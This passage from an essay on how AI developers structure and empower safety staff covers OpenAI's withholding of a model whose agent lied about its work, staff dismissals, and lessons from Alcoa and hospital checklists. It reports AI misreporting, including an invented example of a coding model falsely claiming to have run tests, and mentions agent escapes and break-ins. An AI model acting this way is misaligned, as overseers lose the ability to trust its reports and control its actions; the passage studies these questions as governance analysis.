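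The decision came at a bad time commercially. Anthropic launched a competing model the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to open the next. But OpenAI also faced pressure to be cautious. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was days away. An agent that lies about its work is also a poor product, so in this case the company's interest was probably aligned with the public's.

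The decision is still evidence that Jain's department had some influence two months after the reorganisation placed it under the vice-president for research. The new reporting line did not stop the department from finding the problem or the company from acting on it. Published accounts don't say whether any executive wanted to go ahead, so the case can't show whether Jain could have won an argument with Altman.

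### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, giving their account of each dismissal.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believed he was actually fired for spending months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

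Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to inspection. He said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. In the letter, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and had checked with his managers. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had been using for recruitment. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so, and she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

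OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full statement, which gave no further detail about what the three had done.

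Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI could have a good reason for withholding evidence about former employees, and the researchers have an obvious reason to describe their conduct favourably. They also mentioned rumoured allegations about a "shared board-level memo", and said that OpenAI had never raised these with them. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so they may have broken a rule that OpenAI had set late or explained badly.

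Whichever account is right, the dismissals probably changed the remaining staff's incentives, since most of them can't see the evidence either. In the earlier invented example, an officer raises the alarm when the chance of harm is above 10%. If the officer believes that doing so carries a 5% risk of dismissal, the threshold rises to 12.5%. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing individual cases by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators, which was one of the letter's requests.

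The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, and in mid-November the company named METR as one of four embedded assessors, outside evaluators with working access inside a developer.

David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, resigned at about the same time and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as quoted by The Indian Express. He blamed the confidence of people who have succeeded by being confident, an attitude he called "unimpeded optimism", as quoted by Mint. He thought that changing this from the inside was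 nearly impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Robinson's criticism. He objected to the pattern of fixing problems after they appear, and the August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, while the September pause followed another escape. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a better answer, because testers found those faults before the public had the model. Robinson's case fits two explanations, one about expertise and one about incentives. He thought OpenAI lacked the expertise of industries such as nuclear power, and that the pace of launches left too little time for care.

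### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic has had fewer public upheavals. It once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it dropped that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. This is an incentive problem between companies, so changing whom a safety officer reports to wouldn't solve it.

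The same month, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Sharma's letter described having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Sharma planned to study poetry. The letter suggests pressure of some kind, but is too vague to support any one explanation.

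Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so he was a practitioner rather than a member of a safety team. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

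Coxon also said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, but he worried that competition would push teams to cut corners later. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, publicly agreed with a harsh critic of his employer, which suggests that he did not expect to be punished for it.

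Resignations like this may influence executives. Three days after Coxon's post, news broke that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company might slow down and try to agree a joint pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked the change of tone to former researchers' warnings and resignations, and also to the recent security incidents. The incidents might have prompted the change even without the warnings and resignations.

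On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe for the public. Some thought the problem was solvable, and others wanted training to stop. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic said that it might hold models back even to its own detriment, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security.

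The sources were anonymous, so it is unclear how many of them worked on safety or how well they represented their colleagues. Their fear about profit concerns incentives, but the doubt about whether anyone can control the models concerns expertise across the whole field, so an independent safety officer with perfect motives would face the same gap in knowledge.

Much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Free Press Journal, summarising an Axios interview with Coxon, mentioned that researchers at Google had also quit over safety, typically after years in the job and once their shares had vested. Entrepreneur listed xAI among companies that lost prominent staff in early 2026. Neither account gives enough detail to judge the causes, and the lack of news is weak evidence that safety staff at these companies are content.

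### How far to trust these cases

The public hears about safety staff mainly when they leave. If a tester persuades a manager to spend another week on an evaluation, the company has little reason to announce it and no newspaper will report it. Companies can also choose to publicise the delays that make them look responsible. This selective reporting makes it hard to estimate how often safety advice succeeds.

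Former employees also differ in how freely they can speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He said this meant giving up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. Most people would find that very hard to do, so some people who left before the agreements became public in May 2024 may have had complaints that nobody has heard.

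The number of public critics can be a misleading measure of how many safety staff left a company disillusioned. Suppose 20 safety staff leave each of two companies. At the first, 10 leave because they think the company is reckless, but because of strict agreements only one of them speaks out. At the second, two leave for that reason, and one speaks out. Each company then has one public critic, although the first has five times as many disillusioned former employees.

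Those who leave also differ from those who stay. The most worried employees may resign first, so published resignation letters may be gloomier than the average employee's view. But other worried employees may stay because they have unvested shares or think they can do more good from inside. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing the development of the most advanced AI. The petition is better evidence of concern among current staff than any single resignation, though signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone.

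OpenAI accounts for most of the cases. It may treat its safety staff worse than other developers do, or it may attract more reporters and have more former employees willing to talk to them. Distinguishing these explanations would require each developer to publish how many safety staff it employs, how many leave each year compared with other staff, and how often executives reject the safety staff's advice. The last figure matters most for judging a safety officer's power. None of the cases above is a documented instance of a chief executive going ahead with a release that a named safety officer had advised against.

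## Should safety staff work inside research teams or apart from them?

In a July 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI put its safety staff and its researchers under one vice president. How this affects the safety staff depends partly on which teams they work in and who directs their daily work. A developer can arrange this in three ways. In the embedded design, safety staff belong to research and product teams, whose leaders assess them and set their pay. In the separate design, they form a department that examines other teams' work. In the mixed design, they work in the research teams but report to a central safety head, who decides their pay and promotion.

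### One warning, three routes

Imagine that an engineer training a coding model notices that it sometimes claims to have run tests that it never ran.

Under the embedded design, the engineer mentions the problem to a safety colleague at the next desk. The colleague finds that training rewarded the model for claiming success, and corrects the reward within days. But if the correction would delay the launch by a month, the colleague has to persuade the team's leader, who is responsible for the launch date and writes the colleague's appraisal. If the leader decides the fault can wait, the warning goes no further, and other teams whose models may have the same fault don't hear about it.

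When safety staff work apart from research teams, an engineer who notices something odd in a model must first decide that it is worth reporting to another department. A safety analyst then asks for records and computing time to reproduce it, which might take two weeks. The head of safety can take the result to the chief executive even if the research team's leader disagrees. But engineers never report many of the oddities they see, and the research team knows the model better than the analyst and can dispute the findings. NASA's safety staff had the same problems before the loss of Columbia.

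Under the mixed design, a safety staff member who sits with the research team hears about problems as early as one who belongs to it, and corrects them as quickly. If the team's leader refuses a month's delay, the staff member tells the safety head, who raises it with the chief executive. The danger is that engineers come to see the staff member as head office's informant and stop mentioning things.

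The figures below are invented. They assume that embedded staff get 95% of quick fixes made but get only 30% of costly problems past the team's leader. A separate department succeeds with 90% of both kinds, and staff in the mixed design succeed with 95% of quick fixes and 80% of costly problems.

| Design | Safety staff hear of the fault | They hear of it and get it fixed, if the fix is quick | They hear of it and the chief executive learns of it, if the fix means delay |
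|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 90% | 86% | 27% |
| Separate | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| Mixed | 80% | 76% | 64% |

Embedding safety staff in research teams works very well for faults that are quick to fix, but it is the worst design for faults that are costly to fix. The mixed design handles costly faults best, but only while engineers keep telling its safety staff about them. If the share of faults that those staff hear about fell from 80% to below 45%, a separate department would get more of the costly ones to the chief executive. The theory of friendly boards described earlier predicts some fall, because people tell less to someone who may use the information against them.

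### The case for embedding

Supporters of embedding say that safety staff should be present while a problem is still easy to fix. Correcting a reward early in training may take an afternoon, whereas correcting a finished model may take another training run. They also say that engineers listen to people who have helped them with their own work, and are more receptive to solutions than to objections. OpenAI gave closer integration with research as a reason for its changes in both 2024 and 2026.

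Some safety work is hard to separate from research. According to Stan, Johannes Heidecke's work at OpenAI covered model alignment, rule-based rewards and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Rule-based rewards train a model by scoring its answers against written rules, so the people who write the rules need to work closely with the people who run the training.

Corporate privacy work offers a precedent. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes research by Bamberger and Mulligan on how companies made privacy policies effective. They recommended getting privacy onto the board's agenda, appointing a specialist who worked across departments, and building expertise inside each business unit. This arrangement is closest to the mixed design. They also found that vague outside rules strengthened the specialists, because companies had to rely on the specialists'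 judgement of what the rules required. Safety officers may benefit in the same way from loosely worded thresholds such as OpenAI's for cybersecurity.

The argument for embedding safety staff in research teams is strongest when a fix exists and the team has the resources to make it. When the only safe option is to stop the work, someone has to argue against what their colleagues are doing, and economists have studied why people with a stake in both sides do this badly.

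### Why one person argues both sides badly

Courts use a prosecutor and a defence lawyer rather than a single impartial investigator. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that this is because it is hard to reward one person for making two opposing cases.

A simple version of their model fits a release decision. A chief executive can choose a full release, no release, or a limited release to a few customers. Someone can search for evidence in favour of a full release and, separately, for evidence in favour of no release. Each search takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. If only one search succeeds, the executive follows that evidence. If neither succeeds, or if both do and the findings cancel out, the executive chooses a limited release.

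The executive can't judge the quality of the evidence or see how hard anyone looked, so pay can depend only on the decision. A limited release may mean that the searcher did everything or nothing, and rewarding it would encourage idleness. The company therefore pays a bonus, w, only after a full release or no release. A leader who searches one side expects to gain

x × w − K,

and a leader who searches both sides expects to gain

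2x(1 − x) × w − 2K.

The second search is worth the leader's while only if

w ≥ K / (x(1 − 2x)).

No bonus is large enough once x reaches one half. A leader who already has a good argument for release would probably lose the bonus by finding a good argument against release.

The company can instead hire two people and pay each only when their own side wins. Each will then search if the payment w is at least K / (x(1 − x)), and the company can always set w that high. The next table shows the lowest average total payment that gets both searches done when each search costs the searcher 10.

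| Chance that a search succeeds | One leader for both sides | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 | 20 |
| 30% | 35 | 20 |
| 40% | 60 | 20 |
| 50% or more | Impossible | 20 |

The problem gets worse as the leader gets better at finding evidence, because a second search is then more likely to offset what the first one found. The result is hardly better if the leader can hide evidence. The leader may then search both sides, but if both searches succeed, the leader will discard one finding and present the other as the whole case.

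Mia Glaese's post as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety combines the two sides. Under the model, a leader in such a post would argue for whichever side served them better, and a research leader usually gains from a release. OpenAI's structure is less extreme because Saachi Jain leads the safety staff under Glaese and can argue for caution. But if Jain's case reaches the chief executive only through Glaese, the argument between research and safety may end before it reaches the chief executive, who makes the decision. Nothing public suggests that Glaese has withheld such a case, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this structure.

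### How well the theory holds up

Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, tested a related incentive problem in a laboratory. Their 474 participants played merchants and sales representatives. Promoting a product raised its chance of selling by 50 percentage points, and in half the groups it also cut the other product's chance by 30 points. Kusterer (2014), in *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents*, reports the results in detail:

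| Arrangement | Groups in which both products were promoted | Merchant's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competing products, one representative | 37% | €7.50 |
| Competing products, two representatives | 75% | €7.20 |
| Unrelated products, one representative | 88% | €14.30 |
| Unrelated products, two representatives | 70% | €10.70 |

When the two jobs conflicted, splitting them between two representatives doubled the share of groups that did both. But it didn't raise the merchant's profit, partly because paying two representatives cost more. A company that considers only its own profit may see no reason to fund a separate safety department, even if the public would benefit. When the jobs didn't conflict, giving both to one person was clearly better, which supports placing safety staff in research teams for safety work that also improves the product.

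Some representatives also worked harder than their pay justified. Among those working alone with competing products, 45 had received generous offers under which they would have earned most by doing nothing, yet 18 of them promoted both products. A conscientious person who leads both research and safety might likewise argue for both, though the experiment suggests that a company shouldn't count on it.

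The advantage of assigning two tasks to different people can disappear when one task follows the other. *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2012) studies tasks in sequence, where success at the first makes effort on the second less effective. AI development may fit this pattern, because final testing follows training and a more capable model can be harder to test. After a success at the first task, the company must offer more pay to motivate effort on the second. Someone who does both tasks expects that extra pay and so works harder on the first.

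In an invented example, each task has a 20% chance of success without effort. Effort adds 40 percentage points, but only 20 on the second task if the first succeeded. If effort on each task costs the worker 10, the company pays an average of 30 when one person does both tasks and 33 in total when two people do one each. This is a weak argument for putting one person in charge of both research and safety, because Schmitz assumes that the company can see whether each task succeeded, and a developer can rarely see that for safety testing.

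Dewatripont and Tirole's result also depends on tying pay to the company's decisions. If the company could recognise good evidence, it could pay K / x for each piece, and one person would search both sides for the same average pay as two advocates. An expert chief executive may be partly able to do this, so separation matters more under a leader who can't judge the work. Even so, *Partisan Advocates*, which also considers pay based on the information provided, finds that a decision-maker does best with advocates who already favour their side, and that they cost less than impartial ones. A safety head who took the job out of fear of AI would therefore suit the role of advocate but make a poor neutral judge.

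Unlike a judge, a chief executive usually has a stake in the decision to launch. Advocates also have no reason to reveal evidence that helps the other side, so a safety department may keep quiet about a test in which a safeguard worked, and a research team may keep quiet about one in which it failed. If the research team hides a failure and the safety department misses it, the executive may approve a limited release of a model that should have stayed inside the company. Safety staff embedded in the research team would have been more likely to see the failed test.

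Two advocates are useful only if both investigate. In a model in Kusterer's thesis, written with Achim Wambach and Florian Gössl, a firm wants to merge with a rival and a regulator opposes the merger. The firm has far more to gain, so the regulator may give up, leaving the judge with only the firm's evidence. Suppose the case covers three issues, and each has a 30% chance of holding evidence for either side. If blocking the merger is worth 7.3 times the cost of investigating one issue, the regulator investigates none. If the judge agrees to consider only two issues, the regulator is willing to investigate both, and the average loss from wrong decisions falls by about a fifth.

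A small safety department facing a large research division may be in the regulator's position. It would probably do better with a short list of questions agreed before testing starts than with an open-ended review of everything that could go wrong. But nobody would then examine what the list leaves out, which for a new kind of model could be the most dangerous thing about it.

### What staff in similar jobs have reported

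Before AI developers had large safety departments, technology companies employed people to make their products fairer and more accountable. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 of these people, who most often described unclear accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against product performance, and decision-makers who acted only under outside pressure. Some companies had begun to set common measures and to look for problems before they caused harm, but these practices were not yet widespread.

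The interviewees wanted companies to build responsible practices into every part of the organisation, which supports embedding. But when Rakova and colleagues took early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, the workshop's first recommendation was to let people at several levels veto a product. The workshop also recommended better communication between levels and coordinated pressure from inside and outside the company. People who did this work evidently thought being close to product teams wasn't enough without some power to stop them.

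*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of AI ethics workers, found that companies' policies, practices and results often had little to do with one another. Ethics workers lacked formal authority and had to rely on personal influence, in companies that prioritised products and product metrics. They had to campaign for changes themselves, often at high personal risk, which could be particularly acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

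Much of this would apply to an embedded safety engineer with no central safety head. The engineer's influence depends on being liked, and each objection reduces that influence. In the mixed design, the engineer can at least pass an unpopular objection to someone whose job is to raise it.

Both studies are now dated and provide little direct evidence about the teams that test today's models for catastrophic risks. They also rely on people describing their own jobs. A product manager might have said that some of the proposed changes were impractical, or that ethics staff raised them too late. Still, both studies found that interested colleagues and published principles did not make up for a lack of authority.

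### Does safety work drift towards the product?

Embedded staff may also gradually shift from testing for dangers to making models more reliable. Customers notice when a model becomes more reliable, but not when a safety engineer tests for a danger that may never arise. If the team's leader decides the engineer's bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about measurable work applies, and the engineer is likely to do less of that testing.

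People in the field disagree about how far commercial interests shape the work of safety teams. An OpenAI researcher has reportedly said that the company strongly favours safety work that also makes its models more capable. Harsher critics say that safety teams at most developers exist mainly to reassure the public and to make models obedient enough to sell. Defenders reply that this is wrong about Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and mostly wrong about OpenAI. They say much depends on whether a team looks for useful projects that the company won't resist or does whatever earns praise. They add that commercial and public interests sometimes coincide, since no company wants its model to help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

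Overlap between safety and commercial work can be harmless, but it is a problem when the most valuable safety work has no commercial use, or when safety research speeds up the development of more dangerous models. Some critics fear that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, gives other researchers ideas for building more capable systems. Defenders reply that the big advances came from elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came partly from thinking about how to run many calculations at once. Hundreds of skilled people are also trying to improve models directly, so someone working on another problem is unlikely to overtake them by accident. Defenders concede that this could change once interpretability works well.

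Neither side has offered figures to support its opinion. A developer could provide some by reporting what share of its safety staff's time and computing power goes to projects with no expected benefit to the product. If that share fell after safety staff moved into research teams, it would be good evidence of drift. Classifying projects would involve some guesswork, since research into detecting deception may later improve a product, but even a rough figure would show a large change.

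### Matching the design to the work

A developer can organize different kinds of safety work differently. Staff who write training rewards, build safeguards and correct faults work better close to the research teams, and the company's interest in a reliable product usually supports their work. Release decisions are different because an honest assessment of a model may conflict with what the team wants. A small separate group should argue for caution in those decisions, but it should not rule on safeguards that its own members built.

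The mixed design suits people who connect the safety staff with the research teams, provided the safety head actually controls their pay and promotion. If a research team's leader writes their appraisals and the safety head only signs them, the design is in practice an embedded one.

The safety head also needs to know whether engineers still talk to the embedded staff. One sign is how many faults each team reports before the separate group finds them. If a team reports nothing for three months and the separate group then finds five faults in its model, the safety head should ask whether the engineers missed the faults or had stopped mentioning them.

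## How can a leader without technical competence change what practitioners do?

A safety head who hears that a team has found no faults for three months can question its engineers and probably judge their answers, but a chief executive who has never trained a model often can't. If the executive orders more careful testing, every team can comply only on paper, by skipping the work and sending back a form that records careful testing. The forms will look much the same whether or not anyone worked differently.

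Suppose a proper test takes an engineer ten hours, while filling in the form alone takes one, so skipping the test saves nine. The engineer will do the test if

v + a × d × P > S,

where S is the time saved by skipping it, v is how much the engineer cares about the test for its own sake, a is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that the auditor notices a skipped test, and P is the penalty. S, v and P are all in hours of the engineer's time. Take an executive who audits one form in 20, notices one skipped test in five, and issues a reprimand that the engineer would work 100 hours to avoid. The resulting deterrent is worth one hour. For an engineer who doesn't care about the test, the penalty would have to be worth more than 900 hours, about half a working year.

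The other terms are easier to change. An expert auditor who notices nine skipped tests in ten raises the deterrent to 4.5 hours. If better software then cuts a proper test from ten hours to five, skipping it saves only four hours, and even an indifferent engineer will run the test. An engineer who cares a lot will run it without either change. Companies and hospitals have tried changing all of these terms, with very uneven results.

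### Counting injuries at Alcoa

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa, an American aluminium producer, in 1987. He was an economist by training who had worked on the federal budget and then for a paper company, so he was not an expert on smelting. He told investors that his priority would be worker safety and that he wanted zero injuries.

O'Neill could count injuries without understanding how they happened. The managers who did understand had to tell him within a day of any injury that made a worker miss work, and explain how they would prevent it from happening again. He gave workers his home phone number in case their managers ignored a hazard. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive who had not told headquarters that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. Between 1987 and 2000, injuries that made workers miss a day of work fell from about 1.9 per 100 workers a year to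 about 0.2.

Alcoa is a single company with no comparison group, and injury rates were falling across American manufacturing in the 1990s, though by much less. A manager can also keep an injury out of the count by giving the worker a desk job for the day, but a crushed hand is hard to hide from colleagues who have the chief executive's phone number. O'Neill had another advantage because the workers already wanted fewer injuries.

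### Clearing obstacles

Hospital researchers have tested similar ideas with far more data. Much of it concerns central lines, thin tubes that doctors insert into a large vein so that the tip lies near the heart. Bacteria can travel along the tubes into the blood and cause infections. Chopra and Shojania (2013) recalled that conventional wisdom held for decades that these infections were an inevitable complication of care.

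*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme that treated bloodstream infections from catheters as preventable in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Doctors were to follow five steps: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The national public health agency already recommended all five. The programme added a checklist, a cart with the right supplies, and monthly feedback on infections. Except in emergencies, colleagues stopped a doctor who skipped a step.

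The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a line in place) to 1.4 after about a year and a half. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The overall fall was an estimated 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals. However, the study had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme.

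Hospital executives played a small but practical part in this. When the programme began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine, a disinfectant, in their intensive care units' kits for inserting lines. The organisers wrote to the chief executives, set out the evidence and asked them to stock it, which they could do without knowing how to insert a line. Six weeks later, 56 hospitals had it in stock and 43 had it on the carts. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of the programme separately, so the effect of the chlorhexidine alone is unknown.

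A lay leader can also find obstacles by visiting the people who do the work, but a visit can do harm if nothing follows from it. In a study published in 2015, Anita Tucker and Sara Singer randomly selected 19 hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers watched front-line staff, asked what needed fixing and worked with them to fix it. On average the programme made performance worse, judging by staff surveys. It went better where managers started with easy problems and where a senior manager was responsible for getting them solved. Starting with the most valuable problems did not help.

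The average result is strong evidence because the hospitals that took part were chosen at random. The evidence for the explanation is weaker because the hospitals chose which problems to tackle. Still, it is plausible that staff who describe a problem and see nothing happen conclude that management isn't serious. An AI executive might do best to begin with a mundane problem, such as the queue for computing time that makes engineers cut their tests short. The executive can shorten that queue without knowing how to read test results.

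### Backing someone whom practitioners respect

A lay leader can also work through a practitioner whose opinion colleagues already trust. A 2019 Cochrane review by Gerd Flodgren and colleagues covered 24 randomised studies of such "local opinion leaders" in health care. In the median comparison, the share of cases in which health workers followed recommended practice rose by about 11 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from about 4 to 15 points. This gain is useful, but staff who had followed a practice half the time would still neglect it in about four cases out of ten.

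A government agency ran Matching Michigan, England's attempt to copy the Michigan programme, in more than 200 intensive care units from 2009 to 2011. For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) observed 19 units for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 observed units that took part in the scheme, staff in one said it had transformed their work, staff in five said it had boosted existing efforts, and staff in 11 credited it with very little.

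Agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the biggest influence on which group it fell into. The scheme did best where at least one senior doctor sincerely believed in it, was respected by colleagues, worked closely with senior nurses, and was willing both to listen and to insist. In the transformed unit, staff were shocked by how high their infection rate was. A young consultant then taught the new method by example and had a nurse watch each insertion and interrupt if something went wrong. The consultants had nurses watch them too, so that junior doctors could see the rules applied to everyone. The unit's reported infections fell to zero.

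The same study shows that a written rule can do little when a senior practitioner ignores it. A junior doctor described inserting lines with only gloves for protection, because one consultant did it that way and arguing would have meant a miserable day. Yet the checklist was partly meant to help staff challenge poor practice, according to *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which draws on the same fieldwork. In another unit, however, nurses could order junior doctors to wear gowns and masks because the lead consultant was known to back them.

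These findings call for some caution because staff who had improved may have been readier to praise their leaders, one of the study's authors had been the scheme's clinical lead, and the visits showed only how things stood at the time. But the pattern fits the randomised evidence that respected colleagues have some influence. It suggests that a lay executive should find such a person and publicly support them when they stop someone's work. Asking staff in confidence, as when choosing a safety officer, would help identify candidates.

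### How a safety practice becomes form-filling

In 11 of the 17 English units, the scheme's most visible and sometimes only product was a system for collecting data. Most units struggled to involve hospital executives. Some executives took part only by demanding figures, and one senior nurse said that emails about unsubmitted data sent staff back to "just tick boxing". Only eight units understood that staff were supposed to use the checklist while inserting a line, not fill it in afterwards, and only two always used it that way. Units that went to both training days sent in more complete data, but their infection rates were no lower.

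The infection rates were not always useful. Where staff distrusted the data, they could dismiss a high rate as a recording error. Other units took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to change, though some had not collected the data carefully enough to know. A low rate could also mean that a unit did little testing. In a check of 17 units, the one that tested most took eight times as many blood samples per patient-day as the one that tested least. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes substantial variation in how units detected, diagnosed and reported infections, and says that work on a standard national count began in 2011 in response.

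*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on the use of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. Among roughly 3,700 patients before the change and 4,000 after it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Each hospital's management had to support the project, and each hospital had to provide a local investigator to lead it. Like the Michigan study, this one compared results before and after the change, without randomisation.

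Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. A later analysis of children's operations in the province also found no improvement in complications.

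After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals always reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The hospitals supplied their own figures, usually through a coordinator such as an operating-room nurse. The Hospitalist covered Lucian Leape's editorial on the study under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Haynes and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. Even with the checklist in use, only 57% of their patients received all six of the basic safety measures they checked, up from 34%. That isn't the same measure as Ontario's, but it is hard to believe that a whole province did so much better than the eight hospitals in their study, which had a dedicated local leader and a full-time data collector.

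At one Dutch hospital, which Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Only patients whose checklists were completed were less likely to die than patients had been before. Staff may well skip items when a patient is already in trouble, and Urbach and colleagues thought that such selection probably explained much of the gap. The result therefore doesn't prove that the checklist works when staff use it properly.

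### Why the results differed

| Programme | Before | After | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central lines, Michigan | 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 1.4 | None |
| Central lines, England (adult units) | 3.7 | 1.5 | Units waiting to join, which improved just as fast |
| Surgical checklist, eight cities | 1.5% of patients died | 0.8% | None |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | None |

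Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. Infections fell by 60% in England, close to the 66% in Michigan. But English units joined the scheme in stages, and those still waiting were improving at the same rate as those already in it. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the scheme did not target, were also falling. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this trend and made the English scheme look highly successful. If a similar trend was under way in Michigan, it explains some of that programme's success, but probably not all, because a later randomised trial in other hospitals found that infections fell further with the programme than without it.

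English and Ontarian hospitals also had less room to improve. England's health department had promoted nearly the same steps for inserting lines since 2007, and in any month almost two-thirds of units reported no infections. In one unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it. In the four richer hospitals of that study, one of which was in Toronto, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The checklist's best results came from the other four, in places quite unlike Ontario.

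Ownership probably mattered as well. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) gave six reasons for the programme's success, including pressure on units to keep up with their neighbours, close contact between units, a sense that infections were a problem professionals could solve together, and occasional threats. They rejected the popular view that a simple checklist explained the results. Hospitals that copied only the checklist risked what the paper called "cargo cult quality improvement", after islanders who built imitation runways and waited for aircraft to land. The team, which included two of the programme's leaders, developed its theory afterwards, and nobody had observed the units at the time. The theory does fit what happened in England, where staff from different units hardly met after the training and many doctors saw the scheme as one more government order.

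A lay executive has most control over what to ask for. Ontario asked how often staff used the checklist, and hospitals could report high use without changing how they did surgery. Michigan's organisers asked how many patients had infections, and had infection-control staff from outside the unit supply the figure. The English scheme let each unit decide how to collect its own infection data. It is much harder for a team to fake an outcome that someone else records than an activity it records itself. The four studies can't show how much of the difference in results this explains, because so much else varied between them, but Michigan's approach to measurement is easy to copy.

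Asking for written reasons has the least direct evidence behind it. O'Neill's managers had to explain each injury, but nobody has separated the effect of the explanations from the rest of what he did. The advantage of a written reason over a ticked box is that it has to fit the particular case. A lay reader can notice when people give the same explanation for several cases, or when it doesn't answer the question.

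### Do researchers have to want the caution themselves?

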